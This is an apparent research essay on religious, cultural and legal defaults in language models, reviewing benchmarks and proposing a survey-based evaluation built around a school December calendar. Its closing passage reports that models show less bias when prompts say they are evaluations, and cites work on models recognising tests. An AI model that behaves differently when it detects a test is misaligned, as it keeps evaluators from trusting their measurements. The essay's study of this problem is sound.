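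Grok 4.20 was the least even-handed. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that "you don't need to abandon Catholicism" to learn from Buddhist practice, and warned against "spiritual tourism". It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace". The judge gave the first reply a 2 and the second a 7. Both urged the user not to rush, so a reader who saw only one might consider it thoughtful. O'Connor's endorsement test fits this pair well because an observer who read both would have little doubt that they treated Catholicism as the default faith.

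### When a difference may be fair

Israelsen and colleagues don't call every asymmetry a bias, because some faiths demand more of their members than others and some don't accept converts. Wingate is less cautious in the interview, calling the uneven treatment a form of bias and saying the target should be zero.

Jehovah's Witnesses are the hardest case. GPT-5.4 advised a Protestant who was drawn to them to be very cautious, and mentioned their limits on dissent and their practice of shunning people who leave. A friend who knew about the shunning would probably mention it too, and a model that left it out to treat religions the same way would be withholding important information.

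But the risk of shunning can't justify the whole pattern. People are shunned for leaving, so that risk should call for caution with a Witness who wants to leave as well as with a Protestant who wants to join. The models instead encouraged leaving. Their answers may reflect a view that leaving is worth being shunned, but that view judges the religion itself, which goes beyond warning the user about a consequence.

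The rule against preferring a denomination suggests also checking whether the model applies the same criterion to every faith. If a model warns about family estrangement for Jehovah's Witnesses, it should do so for any strict community, whether Catholic, Muslim or Jewish, where conversion can split a family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told an agnostic interested in the Latter-day Saints that the church's claims deserved historical scrutiny and that he should talk to former members. This advice would be equally sensible for someone considering Catholicism. An investigator could search the replies for each kind of warning and compare how often it appears with how often it is true.

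Zero asymmetry may also conflict with honesty. When Kalman asked about Scientology, which many Americans regard as a cult, Wingate replied that a model should explain it on its own terms and acknowledge the controversy. A reply that does this will probably sound less encouraging than one about a faith with fewer critics. Developers can reasonably try to remove differences they can't explain, but a score of exactly zero would sometimes require leaving out true and useful facts.

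### Newer models and rival benchmarks

The consortium collected its data in May 2026, and companies have released new models since. When Kalman asked whether the newer models do better, Wingate said he hadn't rerun the tests. He also hadn't taken the results to the companies, apart from some conversations with Anthropic about its constitution. The newer models may not do better. CEFE-AI's slides describe a separate test of 1,300 questions about Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, on which newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones.

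The closest thing to an update comes from an evangelical group with a different aim. In *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models in October on theology, ethics and knowledge of the Bible. They report that models still usually answer basic theological and ethical questions by surveying several viewpoints, an approach they consider unhelpful. They also found that ethics scores changed significantly when the question included the words "according to Christianity". The scores measure reliability by Christian standards, so a high score does not indicate neutrality. But the effect of adding those words suggests that models can readily draw on religious ethics, and that its absence from ordinary advice reflects their defaults rather than a lack of ability.

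Michael Graham's complaint about surveys of viewpoints also applies to some remedies for omission. Wadsworth (2026), in *AI and Benchmarks*, reports Graham's argument that giving each tradition 75 to 125 words creates "the illusion of religious literacy". Graham would give most of the answer to the tradition the user asked about and offer other perspectives on request. That is a good rule when somebody asks what Sikhs believe about death, but it doesn't help when a widow who hasn't mentioned a religion asks how to get through the winter.

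Rubens's organisation is preparing another benchmark, for which 25 to 50 scholars and practitioners from different traditions would assess the replies. She expects many questions to have several good answers, and is considering asking the assessors what each reply left out. Their answers would help with a remaining problem in the AllFaith scoring, which counts religious words and so gives every omission the same weight. An assessor could explain whether it matters that a particular reply doesn't mention a chaplain.

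## Answers that assume a country, a legal system or a culture

An answer that gives American unemployment rules to someone in Berlin is wrong, whereas a reply about grief that never mentions religion may be one-sided but isn't false. Wang and Suresh cite a similar case, a 2026 report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated tax advice that had applied American rules to their clients. An evaluator can check this kind of default against the law, which wasn't possible for the advice on grief in the AllFaith studies.

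### One question in two languages

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", and removed every hint of a country. They sent each prompt in English and in Chinese to four American-built models and three Chinese-built ones. Each model answered every prompt three times in each language, once with no system prompt, once told to be direct and concise, and once told to give its single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had produced a reply, labelled all 2,520 replies by the country whose institutions they relied on. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the annotator on 83%.

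The table combines the results for all seven models.

| Language and instruction | American rules | Chinese rules | Another single country's rules | Several countries or general principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no system prompt | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 71.7% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 8.8% |
| Chinese, no system prompt | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 47.9% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 43.3% |

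In English, the models mostly compared countries or kept to general principles unless the instructions required a single answer, in which case they mostly gave American rules. In Chinese, they gave Chinese rules about half the time, whether or not a single answer was required. Asking for a direct and concise answer produced much the same results as no system prompt, so a developer can ask for brevity without pushing the model to pick a country.

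The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. When they had to choose, the Chinese-built models gave American rules in 81% of their English replies. The American-built models gave American rules in fewer than 1% of their Chinese replies. If a woman in Chicago asked one of them about unemployment insurance in Chinese without naming a country, she would get China's rules about half the time and would almost never get only the rules that apply to her.

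These prompts are short and general, and real users often give more context. For *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 real requests for information, including one from a user who specified the Philippines when asking how to calculate value-added tax on a shopping list. They tested three widely used models, and an American perspective was still among the four most common failures. Web search did not consistently improve the models' answers.

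### Free writing and multiple choice

Customs are harder to check than laws, because people in the same country follow them to different degrees. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on common customs in different countries, to build 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party, and the model has to advise the host. In Indonesia, the host would normally put the present aside and open it later.

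Three openly available models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, answered every scenario both by choosing between two options and by writing free-form advice. Two judge models then decided whether the written advice matched the documented custom. Each judge agreed with human raters about 86% of the time.

When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted five English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) much better than the other 70. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

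| Model | Gap in free writing | Gap in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.3 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.6 | 11.2 |

A tester who gave Gemma only the multiple-choice version would have found no default in favour of English-speaking countries, probably because the model can choose a custom from the list that it would not have suggested unprompted. Users seldom supply such a list, so the free-writing results are closer to what they would see.

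Naming the country reduced the free-writing gap to between 7 and 9 points. As Arif and colleagues put it, "users elsewhere must supply context that Anglophone users do not need". When users described a custom from outside the five countries that conflicted with a model's default, but didn't name the country, the models followed the description only 61% to 67% of the time. Adding the country raised this to between 88% and 92%.

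### How American is the default?

Several studies find that models default to an American, or at least English-speaking, culture. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, most of the eight models tested were closest to American values when the prompt named no culture. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that, when no culture was named, 33% of one small model's answers were closest to the United States and 27% to the United Kingdom.

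In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from two large opinion surveys. Each model answered as a person from each of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and also with no country named. The researchers then plotted the answers so that similar sets lay close together. For most models, the answers with no country named fell outside the clusters for all 16 countries.

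The researchers describe this as a Western default, but the plot included no Western country, and an answer can be far from Egypt and Iran without being close to the United States. The instruction to play a person of any nationality may also have changed the answers, and an American persona would have helped to rule this out. The result on language is clearer, because prompts in the local language made the answers less specific to the country. With Arabic prompts, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English, although real survey answers differ considerably between those countries.

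In other studies, some models' defaults were closer to other countries than to the United States. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten unlabelled answers based on the values of ten groups of countries. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They chose the answer for English-speaking countries 11.3% of the time, and those for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa less than 6% each. An OpenAI model had written all the answers, so the Nordic ones may have been closest to the way models usually give advice. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that the default answers of one Chinese-built model were closest to China.

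The default can also vary by subject within a single model. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." for five subjects: time, death, success, family and freedom. For each subject, the model wrote 20 metaphors with no culture named and 20 for each of the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, 600 in all. The researchers converted each metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each of the other four countries, they tested whether the metaphors with no culture named were closer, on average, to that country's metaphors or to the American ones.

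| Subject | Significantly closer to the United States than to | Significantly closer than the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | None |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | None |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | None | Japan |
| Family | None | None |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the default does not consistently favour one worldview, although they also say it is often closer to an American one. The results for death are strong. The three results for freedom and success are weaker, and one or two such results among 20 comparisons could easily arise by chance.

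The results for death have another possible explanation. When the prompt mentioned India, 17 of the 20 metaphors used the same image, a clay pot that breaks so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The default may look distant from India partly because the model's metaphors for India vary so little. That would also be a bias, since the model would be treating American metaphors as ordinary and Indian ones as special.

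### The right framework with the wrong rule

A clue about who the user is might correct a default that is wrong for them. *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Islamic finance, where religious rules also work as practical financial standards. For example, a borrower who pays late owes a non-compounding penalty that goes to charity under a widely used set of Islamic standards, while American consumer rules let the lender charge late fees and interest.

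The researchers wrote 304 questions that have one correct answer in Islamic finance and another in conventional finance. Each question offered four options, one right and one wrong for each system. Twelve models answered first with no cue about the user and then with up to 50 cues, such as living in Riyadh or fasting during Ramadan.

With no cue, eleven of the models chose an Islamic answer for at most 41% of the questions, and five of those eleven did so for less than 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 chose one for 84%, so the default was not always Western.

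The strongest cue was a direct request for an option that complied with Islamic law. After this request, two large open-weight models chose an Islamic answer about 97% of the time, but 57% of one model's Islamic answers and 66% of the other's were wrong. Cultural cues made nine of the twelve models less accurate when they answered within the Islamic framework. The other three, all leading commercial models, got 6% to 11% of their Islamic answers wrong after the direct request.

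The errors probably came more from gaps in the models' knowledge than from the cues. With no cue, Gemma 3 27B chose an Islamic answer for only about 12 of the 304 questions, and about four of those answers were wrong. Those 12 questions may well have been easier than the ones it answered within the Islamic framework only after a cue. The nine weaker models were also wrong more than half the time on a separate set of questions that have no conventional counterpart. A test that recorded only which framework a model chose would have given those models very high scores.

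Some cues also misled the models about the user. An Arabic Christian name, such as Boutros, slightly increased the share of Islamic answers. So did living in the Gulf, even when the user was openly secular or Christian. Elbadry and colleagues warn that names and locations don't establish which rules apply or which system a person prefers.

### Extending the tests to law and custom

Applying the tests for religious endorsement to a model's assumptions about law or custom is again an argument by analogy. Treating users from different countries alike is an obvious counterpart to neutrality between religions, but neutrality between religion and non-religion has no such counterpart. A reply about grief can be useful without mentioning religion, whereas someone asking about unemployment insurance usually needs a particular country's rules.

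When an answer assumes a particular legal system, it makes sense to check whether the answer is wrong before asking whether it slights anyone. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of models' knowledge in many languages, offers a simple way to identify the questions where this matters, which are those that could have different correct answers in different places because local rules differ. Finding the mistake in these answers doesn't require a reasonable observer. The fact that an assumption is old and common might help the developer under O'Connor's factors for ceremonial deism, but it doesn't help here, because an American rule can be well known and still be the wrong answer for a user in Berlin.

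A reply can also be accurate and still treat one country as the standard. *Location Not Found* (2026), a study of questions that name no place, checks separately whether a reply gives the American answer as correct and whether it uses the United States as a point of comparison. A German user might get the correct German rules, with each one explained as a departure from American practice. The endorsement test is relevant here because she could reasonably feel that the reply was written for somebody else, even though it contains no errors.

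The test fits best when a model infers which country's law applies from the user's language. If the woman in Chicago gets China's unemployment rules, the answer is wrong, and she may also take it as a sign that people who write in Chinese don't belong in the United States. That is close to O'Connor's concern about standing in the political community. The reader in Berlin has less reason to feel insulted by American rules, since she doesn't claim to belong to that community, but the mistake could harm her just as much.

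An answer that assumes one country's customs is less certain to be wrong elsewhere or to make readers there feel slighted. Advice to open a present immediately might embarrass a host in Jakarta, but some Indonesian hosts would open it anyway. A metaphor about death can't be wrong for a country, and many readers would feel left out only after a long run of American metaphors.

These methods can't show whether anyone feels left out. Wang and Suresh state that they did not measure whether users notice an inapplicable answer, trust it or act on it. The other studies compared models' answers with survey averages, reference works or one another, which doesn't show how users react. To find out, researchers would have to show the answers to people, as Diamond and Koppelman proposed for crèches, and report the reactions of immigrants and other minorities separately.

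### Asking, labelling or offering several answers

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model either ask where the user is or say at the start which country its answer covers. If it must answer before knowing the location, they prefer a brief comparison of several countries. They haven't tested these remedies on users, but an invented example shows the errors they are meant to prevent. Suppose 100 people ask about unemployment insurance without naming a country. Sixty live in the United States, 15 in Britain, 5 in Germany and 20 elsewhere. If the model gives American rules without naming the country, 40 people get the wrong rules and some never find out.

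| Remedy | Cost to the 100 users | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which country | All 100 have to write again | The model assumes nothing about them |
| Begin with "In the United States" | 40 have to write again, and they know it at once | The answer has limits, but the United States comes first |
| Cover the United States, Britain and Germany | 80 get their own rules along with two sets they don't need, and 20 have to write again | Three countries matter most |

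Asking the user sends the fairest message, and any adviser might ask "Which country are you in?" But Wang and Suresh point out that repeated questions may burden newcomers who don't yet know the official terms. A product could reduce that burden by asking once and remembering the answer. Questions about religion are more delicate. Someone planning a funeral may not want to tell a chatbot their faith, so it would be better to ask what kind of ceremony the family wants.

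A label naming the assumed country barely inconveniences American users and prevents the worst outcome, in which somebody follows the wrong country's rules without knowing it. The label has to come first because a note at the end of a long reply is easy to miss, like the cardboard disclaimer on the Klan's cross. Even with the label, a German user would still have to ask each question again to get an answer that applies in Germany.

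Rahman and Salam favour offering several answers, each labelled with the values behind it, and letting the user decide. This suits their dilemmas better than it suits tax law. A family may want to choose how to share responsibilities, but users can't change which country's tax rules apply to them by picking an answer. In Islamic finance the user often does have a choice, but a weaker model might present a correct conventional rule and an invented Islamic one with equal confidence. The reply would look even-handed but serve users who want Islamic finance much worse than those who want conventional finance.

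A model that asks for the country may still not know the customs there. When the prompt named the country, the models that Arif and colleagues tested gave advice that matched the local custom only 58% to 75% of the time. When the prompt also stated the custom, their advice matched it 93% to 96% of the time. A model advising the host in Jakarta could therefore ask what guests there usually expect, although the tested models also often accepted a false description of a custom.

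For legal questions, the choice between asking where the user is and labelling the answer with the country it assumes should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A label is enough when somebody wants a general idea of how unemployment insurance works. When somebody has just lost a job and needs to know the deadline for a claim, the model should first ask where they are, because an American deadline, even if clearly labelled, is no use to a person in Berlin.

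## An evaluation built from the tests, with a worked example

An evaluator can check an answer about unemployment insurance against German law, but has to ask people whether a school calendar favours one faith, because no statute settles that. The legal tests help decide whom to ask and what to compare. The proposed procedure below combines those tests with ordinary survey methods. Nobody appears to have run it on a model.

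1. Name the population that the model serves and the majority worldview in it.
2. Write prompts for an everyday task that give no cue about religion, country or culture.
3. Collect many replies, using many wordings of the request.
4. Add reversed prompt pairs, which do mention religion and swap the groups' roles.
5. Add control replies, some clearly partial and some clearly neutral.
6. Ask adherents of the majority religion and non-adherents to rate the replies, and report each group's answers separately.
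7. Search the developer's documents for a purpose behind the default.
8. Consider ceremonial deism last, as a defence that the developer has to prove.

### A December calendar for a school class

Suppose a teacher at an American public school asks a model for a December calendar with one activity for each school day, and doesn't mention her pupils' religion. The population is the families in her school district, 70% of whom are Christian. Christmas is part of the majority worldview, so the adherents in the survey are Christians and the non-adherents are everyone else, including people with no religion. The district, the calendars and the survey figures are fictional.

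In many of the replies, the class opens an Advent calendar on the first day, writes to Santa in the second week and rehearses a nativity scene in the third. Others include only snow experiments and library visits.

A single wording of the request would be a poor guide to the model's default. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. On each topic, a model argued for and against a position and wrote passages that were supposed to be neutral. The researchers scored where the neutral passages fell between the model's arguments for and against. Of the variation in these scores, 88% was among replies from the same model, on the same topic and in the same language, to differently worded requests. They attribute this to the wording, because the share stayed the same when they removed the randomness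 from the models' choice of words. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) similarly found that eight fairly small models showed about twice as much bias on one test of stereotypes when the questions had a negative slant.

The evaluator therefore learns more from varying the wording than from sending one prompt 300 times. Six descriptions of the class, ten ways of asking and five page layouts combine into 300 prompts, and the evaluator keeps one reply to each. Requests in Spanish would need a separate test, because Amayuelas and colleagues found that language explained about five times as much of the remaining, systematic variation as the choice of model did.

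In a reversed prompt pair, one teacher writes that most of her class is Christian and two pupils are Jewish, and another writes that most of her class is Jewish and two pupils are Christian. If the model adds a Hanukkah activity for the two Jewish pupils but no Christmas activity for the two Christians, it treats the groups differently. A pair with Hindu pupils would work badly in December, because Diwali falls in October or November and a model could fairly leave it out. As in the study of religious conversion, these pairs test neutrality between religions. They can't reveal the model's default, because the teacher has told it which religions are present.

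The clearly neutral control is a calendar of science experiments, reading and a food collection. The clearly partial one has a daily prayer and a weekly gospel story. The evaluator can ask the model for both outright, so that they resemble the other calendars in length and style. A few Christians and non-Christians should approve the neutral control beforehand, since some believers may see a December with no holiday as deliberate avoidance.

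The survey needs 1,800 raters, with 300 Christians and 300 non-Christians for each of the three kinds of calendar. Each rater sees one calendar, answers an open question about its main idea, as in the 2001 survey design, and then says whether the calendar favours any religion, or having no religion, over the alternatives. Each of the model's 300 calendars goes to one Christian and one non-Christian.

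| Calendar | Non-adherents who see favouritism | Adherents who see favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly neutral control | 12% | 11% |
| The model's replies | 34% | 15% |
| Clearly partial control | 82% | 71% |

Among non-adherents, the gap between the model's replies and the neutral control is 22 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 300), or about 6.5 points, so the true gap is probably between 15.5 and 28.5 points. Among adherents the gap is 4 points, with a margin of about 5.4, so it could be zero. The high figures for the partial control suggest the questionnaire works.

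The 34% is an average over 300 different calendars and could hide large differences between them. For example, 150 calendars could mention only Christmas and draw objections from 56% of non-adherents, while the other 150 draw objections from 12%, no more than the neutral control. The model would then have a strong slant half the time, which is a different fault from a mild slant all the time. The evaluator should record which calendars drew the objections to tell these faults apart.

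### What happens if the evaluator pools the groups

Suppose the evaluator decided in advance to count a gap of ten points as favouritism, borrowing the admittedly arbitrary 10% that Diamond and Koppelman suggested for crèches. Weighting each group's gap by its share of the district gives an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 22 = 9.4 points, so the model passes. It passes even though the non-adherents' gap is more than twice the threshold and the low end of that gap's margin of error is well above ten points.

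The pooled result also depends on the share of families in a district who are not Christian. With the same reactions, the gap would be 5.8 points where that share is 10% and 13 points where it is half. It reaches ten points only when the share is a third. A pooled score is therefore most lenient where the minority is smallest, even though a family that is one of very few outsiders in its school has at least as much reason to worry about standing apart as a family in a larger minority.

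Under Diamond and Koppelman's rule that a substantial part of either group is enough, the model fails. The developer could keep Christmas on the calendar and try a remedy, such as having the model ask which holidays the class observes, then repeat the survey.

Two groups can also disagree so much that an average describes neither. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, had five American and five Chinese raters assess 626 images of food, clothing and buildings from the two countries. Raters within each group were fairly consistent with one another, and the two groups agreed about which country an image represented. But the correlation between the two groups' assessments was −0.12, so images that one group liked were, if anything, slightly less popular with the other. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing a judge model with each group separately.

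Voting can also hide a minority's view. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) uses several judge models, each playing someone from a different culture, to decide whether an answer has a cultural slant. The most common verdict wins, and "no bias" wins any tie that includes it. If two of five judges called the December calendar Western and three saw nothing wrong, the result would be "no bias". This rule prevents some false alarms, but it is badly suited to finding a slant that mainly outsiders notice.

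The category "non-adherents" also combines different groups. If half of them come from secular families that put up a tree every year, the gap for that half might be only 8 points, while the gap for the other half, made up of Jews, Muslims and Hindus, might be 36. The average would still be 22, so an evaluator who suspects such a difference also needs separate figures for the subgroups.

### Purpose first, ceremony last

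The survey measures the message the calendars convey. The evaluator examines purpose by reading what the developer has published. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has trained into its models since early 2024. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This trait resembles O'Connor's endorsement test because both depend on what an onlooker would conclude.

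Another trait is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". This trait concerns conversations about social change and calls for respect for both sides. It is therefore a poor explanation for a calendar that contains only one religion's holiday, though a critic might see it as the source of a Christmas default.

The dates matter too, as they did in the Kentucky case. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies faced the Trump administration's new procurement rules and political complaints about bias. Anthropic's traits are older than the executive order of July 2025, so the company did not adopt the aim of even-handedness just to satisfy the order. An investigator would have more reason to suspect that a developer mainly wanted government contracts if it first announced such an aim after the order.

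For the calendar, this search would probably find no stated purpose at all, which would leave the survey's result as it stands.

Only then, once people outside the tradition have had their say, does the developer get to argue that the Christmas references are ceremonial. It has to make the case for each item in the calendar:

- "No school on December 25" is a fact about the district's timetable and needs little defence.
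- Writing to Santa is an old and common activity that involves no worship, but the developer still has to show that non-Christians in the district regard it as non-religious. It could test new calendars in which the letter is the only seasonal activity. If 15% of 300 non-adherents saw favouritism in those, against 12% for the neutral control, the gap would be 3 points. Even the top of the margin of error, about 8.5, would be under the threshold, and the defence would succeed.
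- Rehearsing a nativity scene would fail, because it acts out one religion's account of the birth of its saviour.

Even if each item can be defended on its own, the calendar as a whole might not be defensible. A child can easily skip two words of the Pledge, but if 12 of 15 activities are about Christmas, a child who skips them has only three left.

### Developers' tests of political neutrality

Anthropic and OpenAI both published evaluations of political bias in late 2025. Each evaluation covers part of the procedure for the calendar, but neither company compares its methods to legal tests, so the parallels are analogies.

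Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two prompts in each pair asked for help from opposing positions, such as the Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. On the main measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Small differences between companies mean little, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which calls for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

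Newer Claude models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came on requests to write funny political stories and to try to persuade the user.

Like the rule against preferring a denomination, this method checks whether two sides get the same treatment. It isn't designed to find a default framing. A model that writes equally good Christmas and Hanukkah calendars on request would get a perfect score on a religious version of the test, even if it produced a Christmas calendar whenever a teacher didn't name a holiday.

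OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing defaults. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each with five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. The neutral versions include everyday cultural questions such as "Are young moms happy?" A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
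- amplifying the user's political slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

A reply that states its own opinion resembles a city that openly endorses a religion, and one that dismisses the user's viewpoint sends something like the message O'Connor described, that the user is an outsider. Uneven coverage is the fault closest to omissive bias. OpenAI found little or no bias in answers to neutral and slightly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, the worst of which had averaged 0.138.

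The example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero either. They are similar to a neutral control, so a reader would need their average score to know how much of the 0.138 came from strict marking.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use show signs of political bias. This is reassuring about how often users encounter such bias, but it doesn't measure bias in a particular default. If one request in 100,000 were for a December calendar and every calendar favoured Christianity, those replies would make up only 0.001% of all replies. To judge the default, the evaluator needs to know what share of calendar requests get a biased reply.

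Both companies relied mainly on judge models, and the choice of judge can change the overall score. When Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's procedure to their 11 models, the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges. But with all three, the problems were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change. These scores are therefore more useful for locating a bias than for certifying that a model is, say, 95% neutral.

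Another approach replaces the overall impression with written rules. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes editorial standards for American politics, developed from interviews with senior experts. The standards depend on whether a prompt asks for a fact, an argument for one side or a judgment about what should happen. They include tests in which the assessor substitutes or removes words, and the best verdict is "approximate neutrality". An assessor could test the calendar the same way, by changing every mention of Christmas to Hanukkah and asking whether it still looked like an ordinary month at school. Such rules might make assessors more consistent, as a definite precedent seems to have done for judges, but someone still has to choose them.

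### A definition based on approval from both sides

The closest existing study to the calendar survey is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated replies on 20 contested issues, such as abortion and gun control. The researchers grouped raters by their position on each issue instead of by party. They define a neutral reply as one that meets two conditions. No other available reply could please one side more without pleasing the other less, and among the replies that meet this first condition, it has the most equal approval from the two sides.

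They compared five models' default replies with a "balanced" reply, written by GPT-5.4, that gave each side a short paragraph. Approval ran from 0 to 1.

| Reply | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

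The two sides gave Grok's default replies nearly equal approval, but both liked the balanced replies more. Equal ratings alone are therefore a weak standard, since a reply that both sides dislike can also receive them.

Stray and colleagues give the two sides equal weight even when one is much smaller, partly to protect minority positions. Weighting the groups equally instead of by population would raise the school calendar's average gap from 9.4 to 13 points, which is over the threshold. This is an improvement, but the average still doesn't show that one group's gap is 22 points and the other's is 4.

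Approval also differs from perceived endorsement. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points when the reply gave both sides instead of arguing only for theirs. A Christian parent might like the Christmas calendar and still recognise that it favours Christianity. The calendar survey therefore asks raters what message the calendar conveys, not whether they like it.

### How the results could mislead

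A judge model would cost less than 1,800 raters, but it may share the default it is supposed to detect. Lee and colleagues tested six judge models, which gave the lowest two marks out of five in only 6% to 16% of their ratings. As a result, on Chinese images that Americans disliked, the judges tended to agree with the more lenient Chinese raters. In the school district, Christians would probably be the lenient group. Telling the judges to answer as Americans helped only partly, which adds to the doubts about simulated observers.

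A judge model can also be accurate for one community and unreliable for another. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, compared five judge models' scores with ratings by members of five African communities, using illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. The judges' scores closely followed those of the Luo and Hausa raters. No judge's scores were reliably related to the AmaXhosa raters' scores, and for the Xichangana-speaking community in Mozambique, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale.

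*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias in international conflicts, took sensible precautions. The judge came from a company whose models were not in the test, a judge from another company rescored every reply, and the researchers checked the results against human ratings and with the countries' names hidden. Hiding names wouldn't work for the calendar, because the raters are judging the holiday's name. A judge model could still count which holidays appear in the 300 replies, since that requires much less judgment.

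A developer might also pass the survey by making the calendar useless. A reply that says December contains many traditions, tells the teacher to consult families and leaves every box blank would seem neutral to nearly everyone. Some judge models reward such replies. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a judge sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one merely acknowledged that an issue was complex and that people disagreed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores helpfulness separately from the consistency of a model's tone. For the calendar, the evaluator could ask teachers whether they would use it and publish their answers beside the survey results. The neutral control must also be usable, or the comparison will favor empty calendars.

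Some raters will answer strategically, and others will see bias where there is none. Stray and colleagues cite the "hostile media effect", in which people with strong opinions perceive balanced coverage as biased against them. One of their raters disliked a balanced reply about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The neutral control reduces the effect of people who object to everything. If 10% of non-adherents always answered that a calendar showed favouritism, and the rest answered as before, the figures would be about 41% for the model's replies and 21% for the control, and the gap would shrink from 22 points to about 20.

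The control doesn't help with a campaigner who objects only to calendars that mention Christmas, or with one who defends all of them. Showing each rater a single calendar, without mentioning the dispute or the model, makes it harder for campaigners to guess which answer would help their cause. The evaluator can also ask at the end how strongly raters feel about holidays in schools, and check whether the gap remains after excluding those who feel most strongly.

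Very small minorities are a harder problem, because a district with six Sikh families can't supply 300 Sikh raters. Stray and colleagues discuss a formula that would guarantee representation to any like-minded group making up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of positions in the reply. A group of 2% would be guaranteed a place only in a reply with at least 50 positions. For such groups, interviews are better than percentages. Ochieng and colleagues worked with only 19 people across their five communities, but each person rated about 40 stories, and the researchers held roughly 30 hours of group discussions. Similar conversations with the Sikh families could explain what a calendar gets wrong, though they couldn't show how common the families' reaction is among Sikhs elsewhere.

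Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that adding a sentence to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models shown. OpenAI likewise warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability, and says readers should consider the results together with its findings on whether models notice evaluations.

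A model might well recognise three hundred tidy requests for a December calendar as a test. To make this less likely, the evaluator could base the prompts on real messages from teachers, keeping their typing errors and irrelevant details. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models recognise a benchmark, and found that the result depends partly on which model produced the ordinary conversations used for comparison. The best check would compare the test calendars with ones the same model wrote for teachers in normal use. Usually only the developer has those records, and OpenAI's study of ordinary ChatGPT replies suggests that a developer could run this check.
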